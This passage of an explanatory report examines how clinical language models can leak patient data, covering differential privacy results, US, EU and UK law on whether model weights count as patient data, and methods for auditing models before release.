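Distillation did best at the higher epsilons. The team privately trained two larger models, one to write synthetic notes and one to estimate the probability of each code. They then trained a smaller model on those notes and probabilities, using no real records. This took 38 to 49 hours on one processor, compared with 5 to 10 hours for direct private training and 3 hours for training without privacy.

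#### Private synthetic notes

A hospital can also train a note-writing model with differential privacy and release only the notes it generates. Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, so the model's guarantee also covers the notes. In Dufour and Duncan's study, models trained on such notes scored about 0.22 at every epsilon from 2 to 6, which suggests that the notes had lost much of the clinical information.

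Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, got better results by generating each section of a discharge note separately from a list of medical terms. More than half of the MIMIC-IV notes they examined contained at least one term found in no other note, so a list of terms could single out a patient and needed protection too. In the most private version, they added noise to both the terms and the training.

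They then trained programs on the synthetic notes to predict broad groups of diagnoses. With both kinds of noise, F1 was 0.52 at an epsilon of 2, 0.55 at 5 and 0.52 at 8, compared with 0.57 for programs trained on real notes. The scores probably show no trend because the test was small. It used only 204 notes, about 163 of them for training at a time, and even real notes gave a modest score with so little training data. A larger test might show a wider gap between real and synthetic notes.

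Two physicians each checked 20 synthetic notes for clinical errors. One found no problem in 45% of the notes. The other found mistakes such as describing omeprazole, a medicine for stomach acid, as an antibiotic. Such notes could help researchers develop software, but a model that learns medicine from them could also learn the errors. The privacy guarantee also applies to each note rather than to each patient.

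### How a private model can still produce PHI

Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, tested whether private training keeps identifiers out of synthetic notes. They fine-tuned three models on 1,304 notes in which realistic substitutes had replaced the original identifiers. Each prompt contained key phrases from one of these notes, with any identifiers removed. They then counted the original notes with at least one identifier that reappeared in the corresponding synthetic note.

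| Epsilon | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 30 | 19 | 28 |
| No privacy | 29 | 25 | 49 |

These figures are averages over three runs, with prompts of up to 100 phrases from each of two extraction programs. Private training made almost no difference for Llama 3.1. With longer prompts, Llama 2 exposed identifiers from slightly more notes when trained with an epsilon of 1 than when trained without differential privacy.

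This does not break the guarantee, which limits how much one note can change the model's output but does not restrict which words the model can write. In one example, the original note recorded that the patient worked at "Alaska Air". Given a prompt that he "continues to work at Alaska", the model wrote "Alaska Airlines". A model not trained on the note could easily have written the same thing. Other identifiers may have appeared in several notes, and the guarantee for one note does not hide those either.

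Sarkar and colleagues suspect that much of the leakage comes from names and places the models learned in pretraining. This is plausible, but they report no count for the models before fine-tuning, so the results do not separate coincidental matches from memorized details. GPT-2's count fell from 49 notes to 15 with private training, which suggests that the training suppressed some memorization. But part of the drop may have occurred because the private GPT-2 used only 5% of the phrases in its prompts, compared with 24% without privacy. A model that uses little of its prompt has fewer chances to produce the patient's details by coincidence.

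The prompts were a much larger source of leakage. When the team left identifiers in them, the count for Llama 3.1 at an epsilon of 1 rose from 27 to 293. Developers who want to publish synthetic notes therefore still need to remove identifiers from the prompts and check the output. Removing identifiers before training would also help with names that appear in many notes, while differential privacy limits what the model can reveal from the clinical details of any one note.

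### Private pretraining

VaultGemma shows what a well-resourced developer could do with differentially private pretraining in 2025. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model on general text, using 2,048 specialised processors, with an epsilon of at most 2 per sequence. When released, it was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start.

Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. They found no copying, even when they allowed small differences. All the non-private Gemma models they tested copied some text.

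Differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. VaultGemma answered 52% of a set of school science questions correctly, compared with 71% for the similarly sized Gemma 3. On trivia questions, the scores were 11% and 40%. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma to be about as capable as non-private models from five years earlier.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that VaultGemma also made more false statements than Gemma 3. The team asked models to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and used an automatic checker to compare each claim with the real article. The checker accepted 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. It accepted 39.1% of GPT-2's, even though that model predates the real articles. The checker often disagreed with human judges, but people who reviewed a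 separate set of articles also found more false claims after private fine-tuning.

Private fine-tuning did less damage than private pretraining. Ramesh and colleagues found that it caused no significant loss of knowledge a model had acquired beforehand, though the model learned fewer new facts. This favours starting with a capable general model and using hospital notes mainly to teach it a task. The hospital can then keep the medical knowledge from public text and apply the noise only while training on patient records. Researchers are also trying to reduce the loss from fine-tuning, for example by choosing which layers of a model receive the noisy updates (*DP-SelFT*, 2026).

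Private pretraining would be harder on hospital notes than on general text, because a hospital has far fewer records to average out the added noise. A hospital training its own model from scratch with the same epsilon would therefore probably get worse results than VaultGemma's.

### Rare diseases and small groups

Private training makes it hard to learn from a few patients because it has to hide each patient's contribution. If five patients in a batch have the same disease, the sum of their clipped gradients has length at most 5C. The noise can easily hide a signal of that size, while a signal from 5,000 patients stands out clearly. Most batches will include no patients with a given rare disease.

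Ramesh and colleagues measured this effect with invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. They trained GPT-2 on the facts for 15 passes and varied how often each one appeared. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At an epsilon of 13 or below, it learned none, even after 900 repetitions in total.

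These thresholds come from a small model and artificial sentences, and the noise could have less effect with a larger dataset. But the experiment shows that private training can suppress far more than the guarantee requires. The noise that hid individual records also hid a fact that appeared in 60 of them, even though that fact was not specific to any one record.

There is less evidence on medical conditions. Dufour and Duncan's private models were generally less accurate on less common codes. However, their distilled model kept 63% of the non-private F1 when they pooled all predictions and 61% when they gave each code equal weight, so performance fell only slightly more on the less common of the 50 codes. Because all 50 were relatively common, these results provide little evidence about rare diseases.

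Membership tests suggest that patients with unusual records are the most exposed when a model is trained without differential privacy. Differentially private training protects these patients, but the model may then work worse for their conditions. A hospital that reports only average accuracy would miss this, so it should also report results by disease frequency and patient group.

A privately trained model may also fail in a harmful way, by stating false facts. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models often did this when they had failed to learn a fact, rather than just leaving it out. Private training spreads probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong answers more likely. If a clinical model behaves this way, a doctor who asks about a rare disease might get a fluent but false answer.

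### Judging a developer's claim

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines give the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. Differential privacy cannot support this promise, because it limits how much including a person's data can change their risk but does not reduce that risk to zero.

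The guidelines arrange the factors to check in a pyramid. In NIST's illustration of the draft version, epsilon is the smallest block, at the top, and data exposure during collection is the largest, at the base. So a small epsilon for a clinical model does not help patients if the hospital leaves the original notes on an insecure server.

Sarkar and colleagues' formal guarantee is weaker than an epsilon of 1 suggests, because they set delta to 1 in 1,304, or one divided by the number of notes. As in the example of the 1,000 notes, a delta that large would allow a procedure that publishes one note on average, although their training did not work that way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend setting delta to one divided by the square of the number of records, which is much safer.

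Bhattacharjee and colleagues give their noise level as 1.25/ε, with no adjustment for the number of training steps, so it would be 0.125 at an epsilon of 10. Jagannatha and colleagues used a similar level, 0.1, and their privacy accounting method gave an epsilon of 403 after one pass through the training data. If the formula describes what Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran, the true epsilon behind their F1 of 0.89 is probably far above 10. However, they merged each patient's X-ray reports into one example, so their unit of protection was closer to a whole patient than in the other studies.

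A useful privacy claim therefore includes epsilon, delta and the protected unit, along with the noise level, batch size and number of steps others need to recalculate the guarantee. It also includes a list of any patient data the developer used outside the differentially private training.

### Do large epsilons still protect patients?

People who want hospitals to require differential privacy can point out that it is the only defence that covers attacks nobody has invented yet. A failed attack shows only that one method failed. For example, clinical BERT models looked much safer until Mireshghallah and colleagues added a reference model to their attack. A developer who had already published the weights could not undo the release.

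But this argument supports only small epsilons, preferably at patient level, and these settings reduce accuracy the most. If hospitals required them, some would have to abandon useful models or keep them in-house. Others might meet the requirement in name only, with an epsilon too large to prove anything.

Jagannatha and colleagues defend weaker privacy settings, arguing that privacy accounting vastly overestimates the leakage from language models. Most of their private models leaked less than 1% in membership tests, including some with epsilons in the hundreds or higher. Wu and colleagues planted 100 copies of each of five invented secrets in their training data. A model trained without differential privacy reproduced three of the secrets. One trained with an epsilon of 8 per note reproduced none, even though the formal guarantee at that epsilon gives almost no protection to a secret repeated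 100 times.

Such a gap is to be expected, because the proof covers an attacker who knows every other record in the collection and has seen every noisy update during training. A real attacker usually sees only the finished model and knows far less about the records. The proof also covers even the most unusual record possible.

Even so, these tests are weak evidence that large epsilons protect patients. Jagannatha and colleagues used no reference models. Dufour and Duncan's attack had an AUROC of about 0.5 on all their private models, but only 0.57 on the model trained without differential privacy, so the noise had little leakage to remove. These results are all averages, which can hide a few patients whom an attacker could identify reliably.

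Clipping, the limit of 50 passages per patient and a shorter training run may have prevented more of the leakage than the noise did. When Jagannatha and colleagues reduced the noise to almost nothing, two of their attacks still gained less than two percentage points. A developer could use the other three measures with little loss of accuracy, but without noise there is no mathematical guarantee.

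A large epsilon is best treated as a precaution that can be worth having, but the developer still has to measure its effect. It is especially useful for a query service that the developer can withdraw if a better attack appears. How small epsilon must be for a release depends on how much leakage is acceptable, but a developer who publishes weights with an epsilon of 8 per note is relying on attack tests rather than on a proof.

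## When does the law treat a trained model as patient data?

A hospital needs legal grounds to publish a model's weights if they count as patient data, because publishing them then discloses patient records. Otherwise, it can share them much like any other software. In the EU, whether weights count as patient data depends on what someone could realistically extract from the particular model. In the United States, it is uncertain how HIPAA applies to weights. The UK regulator accepts that models can contain personal data but has given no precise test for when they do.

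### United States

HIPAA binds health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle protected health information (PHI) for any of them. It does not bind a company that lawfully receives de-identified notes. If a hospital publishes a model that leaks PHI, HIPAA can apply to the publication but not to what strangers do with the model after downloading it.

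PHI covers information about a person's health, care or payment for care, in any form or medium, if it identifies the person or there is a reasonable basis to believe it could. The definition doesn't mention trained models, so lawyers have to argue by analogy. If a model reproduces a named patient's note when prompted, its weights resemble a compressed file, which nobody can read directly but software can turn back into text. But the weights reflect all the training notes at once, and many patients' details may be impossible to recover. The analogy is therefore strong only for passages that the model has been shown to reproduce.

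AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to California's consumer privacy act, specifies that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. But the privacy act exempts PHI covered by HIPAA and generally doesn't apply to non-profit hospitals, so the amendment matters mainly for companies that train on health data from other sources, such as apps.

Under HIPAA, the answer depends largely on whether the hospital de-identified the notes before training. If it trained on identifiable notes, Safe Harbor is a poor fit for the weights, because nobody can find and delete the names in billions of numbers. Expert Determination fits better, since an expert could attack the model and judge whether the risk that the expected recipients could identify a patient is very small. If the hospital trained on properly de-identified notes, those notes were no longer PHI, and it has a good argument that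 the weights aren't PHI either.

Evidence of leakage weakens that argument because it bears on Safe Harbor's "no actual knowledge" condition. HHS interprets actual knowledge as "clear and direct knowledge". Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that the condition may no longer be met once there is evidence that a model reproduces patient information or lets people link records to individuals, though they say its application to leakage from models is legally uncertain. The rule also doesn't specify what happens to data or models that a hospital shared before it learned of the problem.

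The condition discourages hospitals from testing their models. A hospital that tests and finds a leak may lose Safe Harbor's protection, while one that never tests can go on relying on it. Expert Determination partly avoids this problem because the expert has to examine the risk.

Patients can't sue under HIPAA itself. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a patient sued on other grounds after the University of Chicago gave Google records for developing predictive models. The university had removed names but kept the dates of care. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that he had no standing to sue because he had not shown a concrete injury. The case concerned shared records, so it did not decide whether a model's weights can be PHI.

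HIPAA also determines when a hospital needs permission to train. For its own operations, such as improving the quality of care, a hospital can use PHI without asking patients. For research meant to produce general knowledge, it normally needs each patient's authorization or a waiver from a review board, though it can share, under a data use agreement, records stripped of the most direct identifiers. HIPAA requires no permission to train on de-identified notes. If a hospital trains on identifiable notes for its own operations and later decides to publish the weights, it would have trouble describing the publication as part of those operations.

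### The EU test for an anonymous model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A record can be personal data without containing a name. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information.

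The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied this test to models in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

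The words "for any data subject" make this test demanding. A low average risk would not satisfy the EDPB if an attacker could realistically identify a few patients, as with the models Knolle and colleagues tested. The EDPB's opinion lists membership inference among the attacks to test for and says that even inaccurate details inferred from a model can be personal data. But the EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", just as HHS gives none for "very small".

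The form of release affects whether the law treats a model as patient data. Authorities may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one, which unknown people can attack by unknown methods. They should also consider what someone with direct access to the weights could do, and whether the model could be unintentionally reused or disclosed. The EDPB accepts that output filters may do nothing against direct extraction.

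A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to be able to prove it. The EDPB wants authorities to check for documents covering:

- the data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one
- advice from the organisation's data protection officer
- the attackers the developer considered, and the measures taken for each source of data
- safeguards at every stage of the model's life
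- who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results and the ratio of training data to parameters
- what the developer told users and patients about the remaining risk

The EDPB names differential privacy among the training methods to look for, but treats no single measure as conclusive. It also warns that passing a test proves resistance only to the attack tested. If an authority can't confirm from the evidence that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability rules, even if nobody has extracted a patient's record.

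#### Hamburg's objection

In July 2024, five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority took a different view in a discussion paper. It argued that storing a language model is not processing personal data, because the model contains fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them, none of which refers to a person. On this view, the GDPR covers the training and the outputs but not the weights.

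This would give developers a clear rule, but it fits the evidence on clinical models poorly. Any text can be broken into pieces that identify nobody, so the important question is whether someone can put them back together. Ronaghi and colleagues' model copied passages from patients' charts when given the contents of an appointment reminder. Hamburg also doubted that extraction attacks were a means people would be reasonably likely to use. That may be true of a model trained mostly on web text, but typing in an appointment reminder takes very little effort. The EDPB expects national authorities to take "utmost account" of its opinion, so a hospital would be unwise to rely on Hamburg's paper.

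### Who has to be able to identify the patient?

A hospital can often match an unnamed note to a patient because it still has the original, while an outside developer may have no way to do so. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It gave some of these comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information linking them to people.

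In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU explained that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. They may not be personal for a recipient who really can't identify anyone. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the organisation collecting the data could identify them. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

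The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions. According to *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, by the law firm Baker Botts, the ruling also matters for the GDPR because the two laws define personal data and pseudonymisation identically.

The ruling helps hospitals most with controlled sharing. A hospital could argue that a model containing unnamed fragments of notes is not personal data for an approved laboratory that can't link them to anyone. The argument is much weaker for open weights, since the recipients include patients' relatives, colleagues and former partners. The full judgment repeats an earlier holding that impersonal data can become personal when an organisation makes them available to people who have reasonable means of identifying someone. A hospital that plans to send pseudonymised notes to a developer will probably also have to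 tell patients first, even if the developer can't identify them.

The EDPB is updating its advice accordingly. According to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026), the board's draft guidelines on anonymisation, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026, make anonymity depend on the recipient, so the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Chatzitheodorou points out that excluding a person's relatives as recipients of genetic data does not stop someone else from using the relatives' genetic information to identify that person. The same applies to gated weights, because a hospital can refuse access to a patient's former husband, but an approved user could still use what he has posted about her online to identify her.

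#### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacked reasonable means to identify the person. The change would have given a developer who receives model weights, or notes without patient names, a firmer basis for treating them as outside the GDPR.

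EU governments opposed the change. A February 2026 draft, reported by the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2026), removed it, and the negotiating position they agreed in the Council of the EU on 21 October keeps the existing definition. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had also objected to it. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the Council would add wording to clarify pseudonymisation and when a person is identifiable. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations with the Council could begin. The current definition therefore still applies, and it is too early to plan a release around the Commission's version.

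### Lawful grounds for training in the EU

Even if the finished model is anonymous, training it on personal data requires a lawful basis. For health data, the hospital needs both one of the general grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception to Article 9, which otherwise prohibits the use of health data. The exceptions include explicit consent and scientific research under EU or national law with suitable safeguards.

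Opinion 28/2024 examines only one of the general grounds in detail, legitimate interest. A developer relying on it must have a real and lawful interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must show that patients' interests do not outweigh it. Showing need could be difficult if anonymous data or a general model would be enough. Public authorities can't use this ground for their official tasks, so many public hospitals have to rely on another. The opinion does not analyse Article 9, so it leaves open much of what a hospital needs to know. It does cite a court ruling that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, Article 9's prohibition covers the whole collection unless an exception applies.

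Whether a model counts as anonymous also affects what happens when patients withdraw consent. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a case in which patients agreed to medical research and, years later, their hospital contributed their notes to a general model with commercial uses. Some patients then withdraw their consent, but their data have already influenced the weights. If the model is anonymous, the withdrawal affects only the hospital's future use of the notes. If it isn't, the patients may be entitled to have their data erased from the model, which could require retraining it.

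The Council's position on the Omnibus would make training easier in some respects, through exemptions for scientific research and a new provision on legitimate interest for AI. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this provision would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. Even if noyb is right, a hospital would still need an exception for health data. The Council supports such an exception for AI development, with added safeguards. But the Commission's original version was mainly meant for sensitive data that remain in a dataset despite efforts to keep them out, whereas a hospital that trains on clinical notes includes such data deliberately.

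#### Models trained unlawfully

A developer's unlawful training of a model can create a legal problem for a hospital that uses it. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects authorities to ask whether the hospital properly checked that the developer had trained it lawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a court or authority had found a violation, and it should be more thorough when the hospital's use of the model carries greater risk.

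If a developer trains a model without a proper legal basis and then runs it itself, authorities decide case by case how far the violation affects later use. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the violation should not make running it unlawful. This gives the developer a strong incentive to claim anonymity, so authorities have good reason to check the claim.

### Health data spaces and the AI Act

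The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, will create another route to patient records. Most of its rules on research and other secondary uses apply from March 2029. Researchers and companies will be able to apply for permits to use health records for listed purposes, including training algorithms. They will have to work in a secure research environment, may not try to identify anyone, and may download only non-personal data. Patients will be able to opt out.

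Under the download rule, a developer can't take a model's weights out of the environment if they still contain personal data, even if the permit allowed the training. Whoever checks the download will need a way to decide whether the weights are anonymous, which is much harder than looking for small groups in a table of averages.

The EU's AI Act does not define when a trained model counts as patient data. It classifies clinical AI as high-risk when the system is a medical device that needs outside assessment, or a safety component of one, and it requires providers to manage risks. But Tonekaboni and colleagues note that it sets no privacy thresholds for memorization, reconstruction of records or membership inference. A model can therefore comply with the Act and still breach the GDPR by revealing a patient's history. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved changes to simplify the Act,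 which, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), keep its main provisions and risk-based approach.

### United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's definition of personal data after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not replace it. British courts can take *EDPS v SRB* into account but need not follow it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) distinguishes two ways a model can contain personal data. Some models contain it by design, such as nearest-neighbour models, which store their training examples to compare with new cases. Others contain it by accident, when an attacker can infer training data from the model's behaviour. In its guidance on AI and data protection, the ICO tells organisations to reassess this second risk regularly as attacks improve.

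In its December 2024 response to a consultation on generative AI, the ICO did not accept that generative AI models never contain personal data. It said that they may embed training data in a retrievable form, that this could matter especially for openly available models, and that it needed to analyse the issue further. The ICO's position is closer to the EDPB's than to Hamburg's, but less specific about what a developer has to prove.

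The ICO's 2025 guidance on anonymisation includes a practical test of whether a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person with access to resources such as the internet, could identify someone. For a clinical language model, the result may depend on whether the tester assumes the intruder also has something like an appointment letter.

Anonymity doesn't settle every dispute about training on British records. Health staff also owe patients a duty of confidentiality. The dispute over Foresight, a model trained on NHS data, was about whether the data's permitted purpose covered training the model.

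### A worked case: the model reproduces a recognisable history

Suppose a hospital trains a model on notes it de-identified under Safe Harbor and lets outside researchers query the model while it prepares to publish the weights. An employee asks for a sample note about a hand injury, and the model describes a ferry captain who lost both hands in an engine-room fire, received a transplant and later became dependent on alcohol. The output contains no name, but local newspapers covered the fire, and the employee recognises the captain.

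The hospital should first compare the output with its training notes, because Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that models can produce close matches to text they never trained on. The hospital finds the whole history in one of those notes. The model could have learned about the fire from news articles, but they never mentioned the drinking.

**Under US rules**, the note may never have met the Safe Harbor standard, because the captain's injury and transplant could count as a unique identifying characteristic. Even if it did, the hospital now knows that the history identifies the captain, so it can't keep sharing the note as de-identified. It's unclear whether the weights have also become PHI, so the cautious course is to treat them as PHI, stop outside queries and postpone publication.

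The hospital then checks its query logs. If an outside researcher received the same history, the hospital may have disclosed PHI without permission. HIPAA presumes that such a disclosure is a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that it compromised the information. The assessment covers how identifiable the information is, who received it, whether they actually saw it, and what the hospital has done to reduce the risk. If it was a breach, the hospital must tell the captain without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it. The hospital could argue that the note was de-identified when the researcher saw the output, but that argument fails if the note never met Safe Harbor.

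**Under EU rules**, the output is personal data about health, because anyone with a search engine could identify the captain. The hospital can't rely on *EDPS v SRB*, since outside researchers could identify him too. The model also fails the EDPB's test, because an ordinary request produced his history. The likelihood of obtaining his data through queries is therefore not insignificant, even if other patients' data is well protected.

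The hospital therefore needs a lawful basis and a health-data exception both for the original training and for continuing to run the model. It should update its impact assessment and record how it found the leak. If an outsider received the history and this amounts to a personal data breach, the hospital must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put the captain at risk. If the risk to him is high, the hospital must also tell him.

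An output filter that blocks the words "ferry captain" would leave the history in the weights. Retraining without the note is a better remedy under both sets of rules, but the hospital would also need to look for other patients with equally distinctive histories. In the US, the hospital could ask an expert to assess the new model before releasing it. In the EU, the GDPR will no longer apply to the model if the hospital can show that the new version is anonymous, but it will still apply to the notes and to any patient details that users type in.

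## How should a model be tested before release?

European regulators expect developers who call a model anonymous to document how they tested it, and an expert who certifies a model under HIPAA needs similar evidence. Developers can get this evidence from a privacy audit, in which they attack their own model before releasing it. A successful attack proves that the model leaks patient information, but the model may still be unsafe if every attack fails.

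### The steps of an audit

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a model on its discharge summaries and wants to share it. An audit could go as follows.

1. Define who will have access, and to what. If outsiders will be able to download the weights, the auditors should use everything a download makes possible. For a query service, they should work through the interface that customers will use. If the hospital will publish only synthetic notes, they should attack the notes. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found that planted test records designed for attacks on a model work less well when the attacker sees only text the model generated.
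2. Choose what attackers may already know. Ronaghi and colleagues' tiers, from a patient's age and occupation up to a fragment of her note, are a good starting point. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers behind the six tests described below, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that an attack poses little risk if it requires the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. Someone with that much of the record has little reason to attack a model. But a person who holds part of a record may want the rest, so the audit should include at least one well-informed attacker.
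3. Select two groups of training patients. A random sample shows how common leaks are. A second group should consist of patients who are likely to be exposed, such as those with rare diseases, very long records or distinctive life stories. The hospital should report the two groups separately.
4. Run several kinds of attack, with many attempts per patient. If a model reveals a woman's diagnosis in 1% of its answers, a single attempt will miss the leak 99% of the time. The auditors would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.
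5. Run the same attacks on similar patients outside the training data. The best comparison group is a random set of patients whom the hospital kept out of training from the start.
6. Have people review the outputs. In Ronaghi and colleagues' study, a reviewer overturned most of the automated verdicts they rechecked. Reviewers should also read some of the outputs that software passed as harmless, because a story can identify someone without naming them.

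A hospital that trained a model on all its patients has no randomly held-out group to compare them with. If it uses newer patients instead, an attack can seem to succeed just by recognising a new drug or note template. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, offer a correction for such differences between the groups.

Auditors estimate how likely each record is to belong to the training group from the record alone, without using the model. They then count as leakage only an attack's success beyond what those estimates achieve. This correction works only if some records in the two groups are similar. If every training note uses an old template and every other note uses a new one, the auditors can't separate the effect of the template from a leak.

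### Six tests on EHRMamba2

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* provides six tests for models of coded records and tries them on EHRMamba2. This model was trained on MIMIC-IV and generates the next codes in a patient's history. The tests assume an attacker who can't see the model's weights. In most of the tests, the attacker knows either the patient's age or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record.

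The trajectory test measures how closely the model reproduces a patient's history. For 3,000 training patients, the team compared the next 100 codes the model generated with the real ones. The score gives partial credit for medically similar codes, such as two antibiotics, and penalises events at the wrong time. The match was closer when the attacker knew more of the patient's codes. But the closest matches were mostly routine laboratory tests with normal results, so they revealed little of importance.

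The sensitive-attribute test checks whether the model reveals a stigmatised condition after the team has removed the codes directly related to it. The team flagged a patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the histories the model generated for that patient.

| What the attacker knows | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (AUROC) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
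| First 10 codes (AUROC) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| First 20 codes (AUROC) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| First 50 codes (AUROC) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Share of flags that were correct, 50 codes | 41% | 58% | 72% |
| Share of patients with the condition flagged, 50 codes | 2% | 8% | 11% |

Knowing only a patient's age produced no flags. Among the individual cases the team examined, one flagged patient had a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is common in people with HIV, so the prediction of HIV was medically reasonable. Another was a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the histories. The team counted this as a failure because they saw no relevant clue in the record, but falls are a common consequence of heavy drinking, and 31% is barely above the threshold.

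In the probing test, the team trained a second program, called a probe, to predict sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal representations. Its AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.57, so the team concluded that this information is hard to extract. But the probe may have been weak, because the model's own generated histories predicted the same conditions with AUROCs above 0.70. Several of the probe's AUROCs were also exactly 0.500, the score a program gets by giving the same answer for every patient.

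The membership test compared the model's confidence on 10,000 records from inside and outside the training data, using up to 1,024 tokens of each. The difference was not statistically significant. However, the team didn't use reference models, and these made a similar attack on clinical BERT models much stronger. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) point out in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* that a near-chance average can also hide a few exposed patients.

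The perturbation test changes a personal detail, here the patient's age, and checks whether the model still makes a sensitive prediction. The team treats a large change in the prediction as a sign of memorization, a claim examined below.

Finally, the subgroup test checks whether some patients are at higher risk. The team gave the model an age and a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Two codes, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, led to worrying predictions, but a model could link these codes with substance abuse or mental illness without having memorized any patient. The team also tested patients aged 85 and over, about 5% of the database, and flagged none. Few of these patients had the conditions in question, so this is only weakly reassuring.

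The team concludes that an attacker who knows only someone's age learns nothing sensitive from this model, and that the risk grows as the attacker knows more. They call the tests a practical starting point rather than a complete audit.

The first conclusion fits the team's results, but the second needs a comparison group, because a good model predicts better with more of a patient's history, whether or not it trained on that patient. The team reported the trajectory and sensitive-attribute results without a separate score for patients outside the training data.

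In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for another model, trained on the MIMIC-IV codes of 228,508 patients. The model predicted the next 100 tokens better for both groups when given more context. Even with the longest contexts, its accuracy was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for training patients than for the others.

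They also tested 300 patients from the training data and 300 from outside it, all of whom had depression. The attacker knew just enough of each record to distinguish it from every other training record. At its best stage of training, the model generated a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for the training patients and 16.8% for the others. Both rates were above the 12% of all patients with the diagnosis, but because the rate was no higher for training patients, this isn't evidence of a leak. The test could have missed some memorized diagnoses, because about a third of these patients' first depression codes came after position 1,000 in the record, sometimes beyond the end of the generated text.

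### Does a prediction that changes with age show memorization?

The perturbation test works well on the artificial model that the EHRMamba2 team built to check it. The team programmed the model to produce a 9 from any sequence starting with 0 and 1. When they changed the first digit, the share of outputs containing a 9 fell from 100% to about 2.5%. The first digit mattered in that model only because of the planted rule, whereas a patient's age affects the probability of almost every diagnosis.

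A model that has learned medicine correctly should change some predictions when the patient's age changes. Hepatitis C, one of the team's examples, is much more common in some generations of Americans than in others. The team also describes a fall in predicted alcohol abuse at older ages as a pattern the model had learned. The paper's appendix reverses the rule, treating a prediction that persists as a sign of memorization and one that disappears as a sign of general knowledge.

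Neither rule is reliable. A prediction can disappear because the disease is rare at the new age, and it can persist because other codes still identify the patient to the model.

Smaller changes would make the test more informative. Suppose a model gives a 48-year-old a 40% chance of alcohol abuse, and the figure falls to 38% at ages 47 and 49 and to 15% at age 80. This looks like a medical pattern. If the figure instead falls to 5% at ages 47 and 49, the model has probably tied the prediction to one person, because one year of age makes little medical difference.

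The auditors should also make the same changes to the records of similar patients outside the training data. If the predictions for those patients fall just as much, memorization of individual patients isn't needed to explain the result. For a model of clinical notes, a better test is to change something with no medical meaning, such as a randomly assigned record number. If the model then stops producing an HIV diagnosis, general medical knowledge can't explain the change.

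### Planted test records

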